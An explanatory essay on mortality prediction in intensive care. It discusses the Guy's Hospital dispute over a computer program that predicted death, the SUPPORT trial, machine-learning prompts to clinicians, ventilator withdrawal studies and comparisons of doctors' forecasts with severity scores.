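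The staff may also have made predictions in harder cases. In Wales, consultants judged the outlook hopeless for 115 of the 209 patients who died, almost four times as many as the program identified. Anyone who predicts death only in the clearest cases will make fewer mistakes. To compare doctors with the program fairly, researchers would have to ask the doctors to name the same number of patients as the program did, starting with those they were surest about.

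### The broadcast and the hospital's reply

The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed* reported the television interview the next day. Bihari said he had to cut his £3.3 million budget by between 3 and 7 percent. The program displayed a coffin for any patient who was unlikely to survive 90 days. When the interviewer asked whether the program would directly affect who lived and died, Bihari said yes, because it would help his staff "identify those patients who should have their treatment stopped."

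The hospital trust replied that Bihari had no authority to use the program in clinical decisions and had not asked its ethics committee for permission. It said the program was only for auditing the unit's performance. Some colleagues accused him of scaremongering to make a political point before he moved to Australia. The Intensive Care Society's director of audit and research said she knew of no published evidence that the program was right 95 percent of the time. Chang and Bihari published that figure in 1994, but in a German surgical journal, and the *Lancet* did not print Atkinson's fuller report until October.

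Bihari replied in a letter to the newspaper, *Computers do not decide to stop life support*. "Computers do not make decisions," he wrote, adding that doctors and families do. He also said that the trust had not told him to close the system down. In The Independent's *Computerised predictions of mortality*, a consultant at the hospital's medical school thought Bihari might have been trying to draw attention to the cuts more than planning to use the program directly. It is unclear whether the program ever changed a patient's treatment at Guy's. The following February, Riddell (1995) reported in *Guy's Hospital dispute* that the health secretary was threatening to close the intensive care unit.

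The trust's position was hard to maintain, because a rule that the program is for audit does not stop a coffin on a screen from affecting the doctors who see it. The British doctors who received predictions for head injury patients reduced intensive measures without recording more decisions to limit treatment. In the validation that Chang and Bihari described, the researchers avoided this problem by keeping the predictions from the doctors. A hospital that wanted a score only for audit could do the same.

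### Is it unethical to ignore the prediction?

In his letter, Bihari argued that it was unethical to ignore the program's predictions. Doctors already had to decide when to stop life support, he wrote, and they needed objective information to decide well. Continuing treatment that could not succeed caused great suffering and took up beds at a time when, by his estimate, British ICUs were refusing perhaps one in four patients referred to them.

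The argument is persuasive as a case for consulting the program before stopping treatment. The Riyadh team used it this way once during their study, after doctors had judged a patient's outlook hopeless. The team used the program to justify continuing full treatment, and the patient survived. A hospital could require the doctors and the program to agree before anyone stopped treatment, which would protect some patients from the doctors' mistakes. But the lack of a prediction would be weak grounds for hope, since 35 of the 173 patients for whom the program made no prediction in the Riyadh test died.

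In *Human side to death computer*, the intensive care consultant Coakley (1994) wrote that letting a computer determine the outcome was a considerable departure from accepted practice. But he thought that knowing what had happened to similar patients could add to a doctor's judgment. He considered money incidental to the decision.

Using the program as a reason to stop treatment is harder to defend. Bihari described the patients it would identify as "inevitably going to die," but in the same letter he acknowledged that one in 20 would survive to leave the hospital. That figure could understate the risk for patients whose treatment depended on the program. If doctors have already concluded that a patient is dying, the program's prediction changes little. It could change their decision when they still think the patient may recover, and the survivors are more likely to be in that group. Suppose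 doctors at Guy's had correctly judged, without the program, that 100 of the 137 patients would die. All six survivors would then be among the other 37, and the program would be wrong about 16 percent of the patients whose treatment it could have changed.

The coffin symbol also left out information that doctors could have used. The same coffin appeared for a patient far above the first-day limit and for one who had just crossed the limit for a sudden rise, although the second prediction was less reliable. A doctor who saw the daily scores could at least ask whether fever or heavy sedation explained the change.

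The shortage of beds was real, but Bihari's letter conflated it with a hopeless prognosis, which is a different reason for stopping treatment. A family may agree to stop if a doctor says that recovery is impossible, but they might answer differently if the doctor says that the patient has a 5 percent chance and someone else needs the bed. More high-dependency units, which provide more care than an ordinary ward but less than an ICU, would also have freed beds by letting ICUs move out patients who were too well to need intensive care. The Independent reported that only 34 acute hospitals in England had such a unit in May 1993.

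### How much money would it have saved?

The patients whom the program expected to die accounted for 16.7 percent of intensive care spending at Guy's. That figure overstates the possible saving because it includes what the hospital spent before the prediction. Chang and Bihari calculated the saving if doctors had stopped treatment on the day of the prediction and every patient had died the next day. The hospital would have saved £745,213 of the £1,635,000 it spent on these patients, or about 7.6 percent of the unit's total spending.

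On a yearly budget of £3.3 million, 7.6 percent is about £250,000. The cuts Bihari described were between £99,000 and £231,000, so in theory the program could have covered them. But this assumes doctors would have stopped treating every patient marked with a coffin, including the six who survived. The hospital would have saved about £124,000 for each of those six lives.

The best case for accepting such a trade is that the money could have saved other people. Chang and Bihari said it would have paid for the treatment of 500 patients after uncomplicated heart surgery. If more than six of those patients would otherwise have died because the hospital postponed or refused their operations, stopping treatment by score would have saved more lives than it took. That is only slightly more than 1 percent of them, so this is not far-fetched. But Chang and Bihari calculated the money saved, and did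 not show that anyone would have died waiting.

The real saving would probably have been smaller. Half of the patients died within about two days of the prediction, so much of the later spending must have gone to a minority who lived longer, probably including the survivors. Even without the program, doctors would have stopped treating some of the others. Freeing a bed also saves little unless the hospital employs fewer nurses or gives the bed to someone else.

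A study of heart surgery patients found an even smaller possible saving. Holmes, Loughead and colleagues (1994) followed 162 people who stayed in intensive care for more than 48 hours, out of 2,256 who had operations at three British centers, in *Which patients will not benefit from further intensive care after cardiac surgery?* An existing algorithm for general ICU patients made few false predictions of death, but acting on it would have saved less than 3 percent of bed-days. This figure is consistent with the one from Guy's, because 71 percent of these long-stay patients survived and there were fewer hopeless cases to find. The difference suggests that a hospital would need to estimate the saving for its own patients before relying on it.

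Glance's cost-effectiveness analysis, *Intensive care unit prognostic scoring systems to predict death* (1998), addressed the same question for APACHE III. Its model used data from 4,106 patients in a surgical ICU to compare ordinary care with a policy of also withdrawing treatment from anyone whose predicted risk of death was above 90 percent after 48 hours. The policy saved $263,700 for each additional death it caused.

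That result assumed a specificity of 99.6 percent. Of every 1,000 patients in the model, 872 would otherwise survive, and the policy would end treatment for about 3.5 of them. It would also correctly identify about 21 of the 128 who would die. Roughly one in seven of the patients it selected would therefore have lived under ordinary care, a higher error rate than at Guy's.

The analysis also covered the possibility that the score would become less accurate in a new hospital, as the Riyadh program did in Glasgow. At a specificity of 98 percent, the policy would cause about 17 additional deaths per 1,000 patients and save $53,300 for each additional death. At 95 percent, it would cause about 44 and save $21,700 for each. Multiplying these figures gives a total saving of a little over $900,000 per 1,000 patients in all three cases. With the less accurate score, the policy would cause up to twelve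 times as many deaths and save almost no extra money.

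## The SUPPORT trial of giving doctors survival forecasts

SUPPORT, short for Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments, was a randomized trial at five American hospitals. Researchers gave doctors estimates of their patients' probability of survival, along with a nurse to help discuss the estimates with patients. The results, published in 1995, showed no clear improvement in any of the five target outcomes. In later trials, clinicians responded more when a computer's prediction came with a request for a particular action, such as talking with the patient about their wishes, but there is little sign that those requests changed the use of intensive care.

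### Two years of observation, then a trial

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health charity, paid for the $29 million project. Ken Covinsky, who worked on the project's data as a young researcher, wrote on the palliative care site GeriPal (2010) that it was the largest study of end-of-life care ever conducted.

*A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reports a study with two phases. The researchers first observed 4,301 patients for two years without trying to change their care, then enrolled another 4,804 in the trial. Every patient had at least one of nine life-threatening diagnoses, such as metastatic lung cancer or sepsis with organ failure, and 47 percent died within six months. Many spent time in an ICU, but the study covered very sick hospital patients in general.

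The first phase found much to improve in patients' care. When patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), only 47 percent of their doctors knew it. Doctors wrote 46 percent of do-not-resuscitate orders within two days of death. Thirty-eight percent of the patients who died had spent at least ten days in an ICU. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in the hospital had moderate or severe pain at least half the time.

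In the second phase, the researchers randomized doctors by specialty group, so that colleagues who worked together either all received the forecasts or all went without. The intervention group had 2,652 patients and the control group had 2,152. Randomization also removed the main weakness of the French study, in which ICUs chose whether to receive estimates.

Doctors in the intervention group received estimates of each patient's chance of being alive on each day of the next six months, the likely results of CPR and the chance of serious disability at two months. A specially trained nurse met repeatedly with the patient, family and staff to ask what the patient wanted, explain the likely outcomes, encourage pain control and help with planning.

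### The forecast and the doctors' own estimates

William Knaus, who had led the development of APACHE, also led the work on the forecast. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) calculated it from the patient's diagnosis, age, neurological function, cancer status, days in the hospital before joining the study, and 11 physiological measurements from the third day of the study. The AUC for six-month survival was 0.79 in the patients they used to build the model and 0.78 in the new patients of the second phase.

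Doctors who estimated the same patients' chances ranked them as well as the model did, although the model was slightly better calibrated. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.82, which removed almost a fifth of the model's ranking errors. The combination was also better at identifying patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die. Presumably the doctor and the formula made different mistakes. A doctor can see that a patient looks worse than the measurements suggest, while the formula weighs a blood test the same way at the start and end of a long shift.

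This is a good argument for letting doctors see a forecast, but it also suggests that doctors would have learned little from most forecasts. *Commentary (Zhong/Lynn): Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* compared 484 SUPPORT doctors' survival estimates for 1,757 patients with advanced cancer against the model's estimates and the actual survival rate. On average, all three were almost identical. Individual doctors did disagree with the model, but they were too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic. The doctors were therefore not too optimistic overall, though the forecast could still correct a doctor's estimate for a particular patient.

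The patients were the ones who were too optimistic. According to Zhong and Lynn, those who accepted that they had a 10 percent chance of dying within six months were much more likely to prefer comfort care to longer life. The patients therefore had the most to learn from the forecasts, but they depended on a doctor or nurse to share the forecasts with them.

### No clear benefit on any target

Connors and colleagues reported these differences between the two groups, where a ratio of 1 means no difference:

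| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90–1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want CPR | 1.22 | 0.99–1.49 |
| Days in an ICU, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87–1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00–1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99–1.12 |

The result for days before death is the most relevant to life support, and it is fairly precise. Its confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than 13 percent, which is about 1.3 days for a patient who would otherwise have spent ten days in an ICU, on a ventilator or in a coma.

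Doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes came closest to improving, and a modest gain is quite possible. But pain increased by almost as much, and it would be odd to credit the intervention with the gain while dismissing the increase in pain as chance.

Doctors could have shifted treatment from patients with poor forecasts to those with good ones, as they did in the British head injury study, without changing the figure for hospital resources. But a large cut in treatment for patients with poor forecasts should have shown up in the count of days before death, which covers only patients who died.

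The forecasts also led to very few extra conversations. In the control group, 37 percent of patients discussed their wishes about CPR with a doctor, compared with 40 percent in the intervention group.

### Eleven explanations

Critics offered many reasons for the result. Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted those published by the end of 1998 into 11 categories. Six concern the delivery of the intervention, three concern the measurement of its effects, and two concern the theory behind it. The trial's own data can test only some of them:

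| Type | Explanation | Could SUPPORT's data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Staff did not carry out the plan | Yes, from delivery records and nurses' logs |
| Delivery | Doctors ignored the nurses too easily | Partly, since the logs count contacts but not their influence |
| Delivery | The approach was too polite | No, this needs a comparison with a more forceful version |
| Delivery | The information was badly presented | No, this needs a comparison with another format |
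| Delivery | It did not focus on primary care doctors | No, this needs a version that did |
| Delivery | It needed more years, or an earlier start with each patient | Partly, by comparing patients from early and late in the trial |
| Measurement | The choice of patients hid an effect | Partly, by comparing types of patient |
| Measurement | It treated resuscitation as a simple yes or no | Partly, from outcomes that do not depend on such orders |
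| Measurement | It needed better outcome measures | Only for outcomes the team recorded |
| Theory | Usual care had no serious flaws | Yes, from the first phase |
| Theory | Improving individual decisions is the wrong way to improve care | No, this needs a trial that changes routine care |

The records rule out the simplest delivery failure, that the forecasts did not reach doctors. *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention* (Murphy, Kreling and colleagues, 2000) reports that the medical team received the forecast on time on the third day in 83 percent of cases. Nurses considered themselves fully involved in 81 percent of cases. On average they had 8.5 contacts with each patient and 7.6 with the family member or other person who spoke for the patient, but only 3.5 with doctors.

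Murphy and colleagues concluded that the staff had carried out the intervention "vigorously and completely." That is reasonable for the forecasts but generous for the other half of the plan, which was to tell doctors what patients wanted. The patient's own account of those wishes was unavailable in the first week in 56 percent of cases. Only 39 percent of the remaining accounts arrived on time, so the team received a timely report from the patient in about one case in six. The figure for reports from family members was higher, at 72 percent. Doctors may also not have read every report that arrived on time.

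The nurses doubted that the chosen outcomes would show an effect, and they may have comforted families in ways that the number of ICU days wouldn't reflect. But the choice of outcomes doesn't explain why the number of conversations hardly changed, since the intervention was meant to encourage them and the researchers measured them directly.

The claim that usual care had no serious flaws is hard to accept, given how much pain families reported. But some patients may not have talked with their doctors because they didn't want to. *Dying patients may not want to discuss treatment* reports that, of 1,832 patients from the second phase, fewer than a quarter had discussed their wishes about CPR with their doctors. Of the others, 58 percent did not want to.

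Lynn and colleagues considered the first ten explanations one at a time and judged each inadequate to account for the failure. This method can miss several small failures that add up to a large one. Suppose the forecast arrives in 83 percent of cases, half of the doctors read it, it differs enough from their own estimate to matter in a fifth of those cases, and a third of those doctors then change the treatment. Treatment would change for fewer than 3 percent of patients. No single step would have ruined the intervention, but a trial of this size would probably detect no effect.

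### Do people decide by weighing probabilities?

The investigators leaned toward the eleventh explanation. They had designed SUPPORT on the assumption that a doctor would learn the probability of survival and discuss it with the patient, who would weigh it and state a preference, and that treatment would follow that preference. In *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions*, Lynn, Arkes and colleagues (2000) argued that routine and social expectations may shape a patient's care more than any such decision. They suggested changing ordinary hospital practice, or the way hospitals are paid, instead of trying to improve individual decisions.

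Zhong and Lynn supported this view with evidence that where SUPPORT patients died correlated strongly with the number of hospital beds available locally. That is hard to explain if patients and doctors were mainly weighing the chance of survival against the burdens of treatment. But areas with many hospital beds may differ in other ways that affect where people die, such as how much help a dying person can get at home.

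The trial is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears. Conversations about CPR were only 3 percentage points more common in the intervention group, so SUPPORT provides little evidence about how patients decide once they have heard the odds. The doctors did receive the odds, but even a doctor who weighed probabilities perfectly would have no reason to change treatment after reading an estimate that matched her own. The result is still evidence against the idea that accurate forecasts and a helpful nurse would be enough. Connors and colleagues concluded that "more proactive and forceful measures may be needed."

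### Prompts that ask for something specific

Researchers have since tried such measures in hospitals and outpatient clinics. Some trials in cancer care aimed to encourage the *serious illness conversation*, a structured talk about what the patient understands and wants. The best-known trial, reported in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020), included 14,607 patients and 78 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania. Groups of clinics started the intervention at different times, in random order. A machine-learning model used electronic health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, excluding anyone whose risk was below 10 percent. Unless they had opted out, they got a text message on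 the morning of the visit suggesting a conversation. They also received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'.

Conversations with high-risk patients rose from 3.6 to 15.2 percent of visits. Manz and colleagues could not tell how much of the increase came from the prediction, because clinicians received it together with the reminders and the comparison with their peers. The list also described the high-risk patients as people who might benefit from a conversation, which turned the forecast into a request. In SUPPORT, doctors had received a curve of survival probabilities and had to work out for themselves what to do about it.

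The effect lasted. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that, after 40 weeks and 20,506 patients, conversations took place at 13.5 percent of high-risk visits, compared with 3.4 percent before the intervention. Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days fell from 10.4 to 7.5 percent. The odds of such treatment were 75 percent lower after statistical adjustment, but the raw figures imply a fall of only about 30 percent, so most of the apparent effect comes from the adjustment and deserves some caution.

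ICU use did not measurably change. Before the intervention, 16.9 percent of patients entered an ICU in the last 30 days of life, compared with 15.7 percent afterward. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 0.54 to 1.98, so the intervention could have nearly halved the odds or nearly doubled them. Hospital deaths and enrollment in hospice, which provides comfort care for dying patients, also stayed about the same.

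Adding more prompts had a small effect. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,450 high-risk patients whose clinicians all received the text reminders. Over six months, 11.2 percent of patients with the reminders alone had a recorded conversation. Adding either comparisons between clinicians or a short patient questionnaire made no difference, but adding both raised the figure to 14.1 percent. Aggressive treatment near death did not measurably change. The questionnaire may help explain why, since 62 percent of the patients who answered it were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer, and a good conversation with such a patient can lead to more treatment.

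The strongest effect came from offering palliative care by default. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) randomized 15 clinics in Tennessee that were treating 562 eligible patients with advanced cancer. In the intervention clinics, a nurse offered the patient a visit with a palliative care specialist unless the clinician objected within 48 hours and gave a reason. Clinicians allowed the offer for 90 percent of patients, and 44 percent saw a specialist, compared with 8 percent in the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6.5 percent received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1 percent in the other clinics, but quality of life did not improve. The algorithm counted risk factors from a palliative care guideline and did not forecast death, so the trial is evidence for the effect of defaults more than of predictions.

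The newest overview, *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026), covers 51 studies of prompts to clinicians, with or without a mortality prediction. In the randomized trials, prompts roughly doubled the odds of a recorded discussion (odds ratio 2.20, interval 1.52 to 3.18). None of the five studies that measured length of hospital stay found a change, although two studies reported fewer ICU admissions. Poco and colleagues rated none of the randomized trials as having a low risk of bias. Results varied so much that a new hospital could see a large effect or none.

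### From the cancer clinic to the ICU

A forecast that only prompts a conversation can often be wrong without doing much harm. In the 40-week Pennsylvania results, only 35 percent of the patients the model flagged as high-risk died by the end of follow-up. Raising the subject with the rest may have upset a few of them, but many probably had good reason to talk about a serious cancer anyway. If doctors used the same list to stop life support, the prediction of death would be wrong for most of the people on it. Cancer outpatients can also usually speak for themselves and come back next month, whereas a patient on a ventilator is often sedated and the family may have only days to decide.

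Outside cancer care, warning medical teams that older patients were likely to die did not clearly reduce ICU admissions. In *Impact of a prospective feedback loop aimed at reducing non-beneficial treatments*, White, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied 4,268 hospital patients in Australia, aged 75 or over, whom two screening tools had identified as near the end of life. During the intervention, staff flagged these patients to their medical teams, who could also receive emails explaining the result. The share of patients admitted to an ICU fell by an estimated 1 percentage point, but the uncertainty interval included no change. Discussions and other reviews of care appeared to get worse, although the pandemic disrupted all three hospitals.

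The trial closest to decisions about life support took place in 17 ICUs in North Carolina. Courtright, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients*, followed 3,500 hospital stays by patients with a chronic serious illness who had been on a ventilator for at least 48 hours. One prompt in the electronic record had some clinicians predict whether the patient would be alive in six months and how well the patient would be functioning. Another had them record whether they had offered care focused on comfort and, if not, why not. Some units used both prompts, and clinicians completed them for 75 percent of patients.

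Neither prompt changed hospital deaths or the main outcome, length of stay. The prediction prompt alone had no effect on any measured outcome. With the comfort-care prompt, 10.9 percent of patients went to hospice, compared with 7.3 percent under usual care, and comfort-care orders came after 3.6 days instead of 4.5. These were two of 22 secondary outcomes, so chance could account for them. In Smith's podcast *Nudges for Prognosis and Comfort Care in the ICU*, Courtright replied that it was easy to see how the prompt would produce exactly these two effects. That is a fair point, but a second trial would be more convincing.

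Courtright said the team had expected the prediction prompt to work because, in an earlier simulation, clinicians who had to focus on a patient's prognosis were more willing to offer comfort care. A more realistic study by the same researcher later found no effect. Doctors' answers about imaginary patients evidently don't reliably predict what they do on a busy ward round.

This trial asked clinicians for their own predictions and did not give them a computer's, so it leaves open whether an ICU doctor would act on a forecast that contradicted her judgment. That is when a forecast could do the most good or harm. Ghoshal, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *How prognostic information influences care planning in adult intensive care units*, propose that this depends on the unit. A poor prognosis may lead to an early talk with the family where the law and hospital policy clearly allow doctors to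 limit treatment, but doctors who fear being sued may respond to the same prognosis by continuing treatment they think is useless. They plan to test this hypothesis against published studies.

Scott Halpern, another of the North Carolina investigators, argued on the podcast that hospitals need not wait for perfect evidence, because the comfort care prompt costs almost nothing and it is hard to imagine it harming anyone. The cost is low, but a family might accept an early offer of comfort care for someone who would have recovered. The similar death rates are reassuring up to a point. If the trial's four groups had been equal in size, the margin of error for the difference in deaths between any two would have been at least 4 percentage points either way, or about 40 deaths per 1,000 patients.

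## What decided the withdrawal of ventilators in 15 intensive care units

Doctors who take a patient off a ventilator usually rely on their own forecast. In a 1995 questionnaire, Deborah Cook found that clinicians disagreed about identical written cases. She and her colleagues later studied real decisions in 15 ICUs, and they reported in 2003 that withdrawal was more closely associated with how doctors expected patients to fare and what they thought patients wanted than with age or measured severity. Other studies suggest that doctors rank patients by risk better than the older scores do, but are too pessimistic about the patients they consider sickest.

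### Four factors that went with withdrawal

The study covered 851 patients on ventilators whom staff expected to stay in the ICU for at least three days. Relias Media's *Why Physicians Withdraw Ventilatory Support in the ICU*, a commentary by physician Uday Nanavaty, reports that 539 came off the ventilator successfully and 146 died on it. Doctors withdrew ventilators from the other 166 because they expected these patients to die, but six survived.

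Cook and colleagues reported their results as hazard ratios. The hazard here is the rate at which ventilators are withdrawn from patients who are still on them. A hazard ratio of 2 for some characteristic means that, at any given time, withdrawal happens at twice the rate in patients with that characteristic as in otherwise similar patients without it.

If doctors withdrew the ventilator from 4 percent of the remaining patients each day, a hazard ratio of 3.49 would raise that to about 13 percent. After five days, leaving aside patients who die or recover, doctors would have withdrawn it from 51 percent of patients instead of 18 percent. These shares differ by less than a factor of 3.49 because, at the higher rate, fewer patients remain on ventilators each day.

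Four factors stood out:

| Factor | Hazard ratio for withdrawal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor believed the patient did not want life support | 4.19 | 2.57–6.81 |
| Doctor predicted a chance of surviving the ICU below 10% | 3.49 | 1.39–8.79 |
| Doctor predicted severe cognitive impairment | 2.51 | 1.28–4.94 |
| Patient needed drugs to support the circulation | 1.78 | 1.20–2.66 |

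The order in the table is uncertain because the interval for the survival forecast is wide. The forecast's true effect could be smaller than that of the drugs or larger than that of the patient's supposed wishes. Still, both forecasts in the table came from the doctor. The researchers also recorded severity scores, but these added little to the explanation of why ventilators were withdrawn.

### Why severity seemed to drop out

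Doctors did consider how sick their patients were. A doctor who predicts that a patient will die has usually looked at the same failing organs that a severity score counts. In an analysis that includes both the score and the prediction, the prediction can account for everything the two share. Severity may therefore have influenced the decision a great deal by shaping the doctor's prediction.

The choice of patients probably weakened the apparent effect of severity further. According to Relias Media, the analysis of withdrawal covered only the 300 patients at relatively high risk of dying. Of these, 107 had the ventilator withdrawn, 105 died on it and 88 recovered enough to breathe without it. These 300 would have differed less in severity than the full 851.

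Age may also have mattered more than the main result implies. Nanavaty pointed out that doctors withdrew ventilators from patients who were 64 years old on average, compared with 60 for those who died on the ventilator.

Studies of other patients have found a link between severity and decisions to limit life support. One analysis in *Proceedings of Réanimation 2019, the French Intensive Care Society International Congress* covered 1,382 patients with weakened immune systems and failing lungs. Each additional SOFA point at admission raised the odds of such a decision by 6.5 percent, and each year of age raised them by 2.4 percent. *Withholding or withdrawal of treatment under French rules*, a study of 43 French ICUs, found that doctors tended to take the more active steps, such as stopping a treatment already under way, when patients had higher severity scores.

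The largest hazard ratio in Cook's study, 4.19 for the doctor's belief about the patient's wishes, is also hard to interpret. Few ICU patients can say what they want. Relias Media's *Withdrawing Life Support* cites a study of 179 patients for whom doctors had recommended limiting life support. Only 3 percent could take part in the decision, and 4 percent had left written instructions. The doctor's belief therefore usually depends on the family. A doctor who expects a patient to die may ask the family about the patient's wishes sooner, and a family that has just heard a bleak forecast may be more likely to answer that the patient would not want to go on like this. Some of the association with the patient's wishes could therefore be an effect of the doctor's forecast, and an observational study cannot separate the two.

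### More predictions of death than deaths

Rocker, Cook and colleagues (2004), in *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, compared the forecasts with deaths in the ICU for the same 851 patients. Doctors put the chance of survival below 10 percent at least once during the stay for 341 patients. Only 304 of the 851 died in the ICU, so at least 37 of the 341 (11 percent) survived their stay. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, fewer than 34 survivors would have been expected. The real number was probably higher, since doctors must have given some of the patients who died a better chance.

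A doctor's forecast of a less than 10 percent chance of survival strongly predicted death, even after adjustment for severity, while a nurse's forecast added nothing to the prediction. The link between doctors' forecasts and death was strongest in patients with less organ failure and in those who had not asked to limit life support. Doctors may have noticed dangers that the measurements missed. Rocker and colleagues also found that doctors withdrew ventilators, circulation drugs and dialysis more often after such a forecast, so their pessimism may have affected who died, especially when the outcome was still uncertain.

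The patient's preference to limit life support had a hazard ratio for death of 10.22, far higher than the ratio for any measure of illness. A preference does not make a patient sicker, so much of that ratio presumably came from treatment that doctors stopped or never started.

Rocker and colleagues concluded that doctors' forecasts predicted death more powerfully than severity did, but that comparison depends on the units. Five extra APACHE II points multiplied the hazard of death by 1.16, while twenty would multiply it by 1.8. Five extra points on their daily organ dysfunction score multiplied the hazard by 2.50, and ten would multiply it by 6.25. A single ranking of these factors is not very informative, because a forecast that is either above or below 10 percent can't be scaled up in the same way.

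### The same patient, different doctors

If the doctor's forecast matters this much, it also matters which doctor makes it. For *Results from the national sepsis practice survey* (2009), O'Brien, Aberegg and colleagues mailed written cases to American critical care specialists. Each described a man on a ventilator with pneumonia and septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. His APACHE II score was always 25, but he was either 50 or 70 years old, normal weight or obese, and with or without early-stage lung cancer.

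For the 50-year-old of normal weight without cancer, the median estimate of the risk of death among 285 doctors was 37 percent, and the middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 10 to 69 percent. Across all versions of the case, the median was 47 percent and the range was 17 to 78 percent. The 1985 APACHE II equation gives a risk of about 53 percent for a score of 25, before adjusting for diagnosis, so the doctors as a group were close to the equation's estimate, but many individual doctors were far from it.

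These differences carried over into treatment recommendations. Each additional 10 percentage points of predicted mortality raised the odds of a recommendation to limit care by 29 percent. At that rate, a doctor who predicted 78 percent mortality would have almost five times the odds of recommending limits as one who predicted 17 percent. Most of the recommended limits were do-not-resuscitate orders alone. Only 41 percent of the specialists replied, but there is no evidence that the others would have agreed with one another.

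Doctors still disagree when they know what the patient wants. Smirdec, Jourdain and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists*, asked 123 French ICU doctors ten questions about limiting treatment for each of eight real outpatients with severe chronic disease. The doctors answered first without the patient's written wishes and then with them. The average number of limits rose from 4.9 to 6.0 out of ten, but agreement between doctors did not improve, going from 0.42 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

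The doctors' age, religion and experience did not explain their answers in that study. But in an older American survey, *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support* (1995), younger doctors and specialists reported withdrawing life support more often. In *Variability in the pediatric intensivists' threshold for withdrawal/limitation of life support* (Gresiuk and Joffe, 2011), a survey of four children's ICUs, 74 percent of nurses disagreed that all their doctors had the same threshold for suggesting withdrawal to a family.

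Units also differ in how often they limit life support. *Variation in decisions to forgo life-sustaining therapies in US ICUs* (2014) examined 269,002 patients in 153 units. After adjustment for differences between patients, the probability of such a decision still varied about sixfold between units. Caroline Quill, one of the researchers, said in a Penn Medicine news release that severity, age and other patient factors explained a significant amount of the variation, but that the ICU's culture and its doctors' habits probably played a major role.

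A similar spread appeared among patients with a single disease. *Limitation of life-sustaining therapies in critically ill patients with COVID-19* estimated that doctors limited treatment for 12.5 percent of patients on average, but that the share in most centers would fall between 4.7 and 29.1 percent. Differences in the patients and in what their families wanted must explain some of this spread, but probably not all of it.

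The American study also found that units more willing to limit life support tended to have more deaths than a severity model predicted. Knaus and his colleagues built APACHE to compare hospitals, but a hospital can look worse than another partly because its doctors stop treatment sooner.

### The case for deferring to the score

Disagreement this wide is the best argument for using a score to forecast a patient's risk. If doctors give the same man anything from a 10 to a 69 percent risk of dying, many of them must be far from the truth, whatever his true risk is. A score gives him the same risk at any hour and in every hospital that fills in the sheet correctly.

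The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that simple statistical rules usually predict at least as well as experts, and later comparisons in many fields have mostly supported him. A rule can do this without using more information than the expert has. Even an expert who picks out the right facts may weigh them differently from one case to the next, and that inconsistency alone makes predictions less accurate.

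If this pattern held in intensive care, overriding the score would make forecasts worse on average. A doctor who wanted to be right as often as possible would use the score's number even when it seemed wrong, because the feeling that a patient is an exception would be unreliable.

Deferring to the score is justified only if there is evidence that it predicts better than the doctor for the same patients. Consistency is not enough, because a formula can be consistently wrong, and averaging several doctors' estimates would also reduce inconsistency.

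### Doctors against scores

Sinuff, Adhikari and colleagues (2006), in *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit*, reviewed 12 studies that compared doctors' predictions with those of severity scores on the first day in the ICU. *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models* (2013) extended the comparison to days two through seven, with models that followed the course of organ failure. *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients* (2023) describes BioVent, a study in which the staff of five ICUs in Austria, France and Switzerland were asked to estimate the survival of 961 patients shortly after they went on a ventilator.

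| Comparison | Doctors' AUC | Score's or model's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sinuff and colleagues, seven studies, first day | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| *Assessing and combining repeated prognosis of physicians and temporal models*, days two to seven | 0.78–0.79 | 0.71–0.74 |
| BioVent, start of ventilation | 0.75–0.78 | 0.67–0.72 |

Doctors ranked patients better in the first two comparisons and at least as well in BioVent. SUPPORT had found doctors and its model about equal. These results don't fit the usual pattern for statistical rules. Part of the doctors' advantage probably comes from seeing much that isn't recorded on the scoring sheet. Another part may be artificial, because doctors help decide whether the patients they expect to die remain on life support. Sinuff and colleagues considered both doctors' and statistical predictions only moderately accurate and of limited use for decisions on the first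 day.

Doctors are worse at estimating a patient's chance of survival than at ranking patients by risk. In BioVent, when staff put the chance of survival between 0 and 60 percent, the share of patients who survived 28 days was about 20 percentage points higher than the estimate. Roughly one in five of the patients they gave almost no chance survived, which is about as bad as the Riyadh program's record in Glasgow. Nurses, junior doctors and senior doctors all underestimated survival. They made these estimates early, before most decisions to withdraw would arise, and doctors may become more realistic after several days. But a rule like "consider stopping below 10 percent" would have covered many patients whose real chance was nearer 30 percent.

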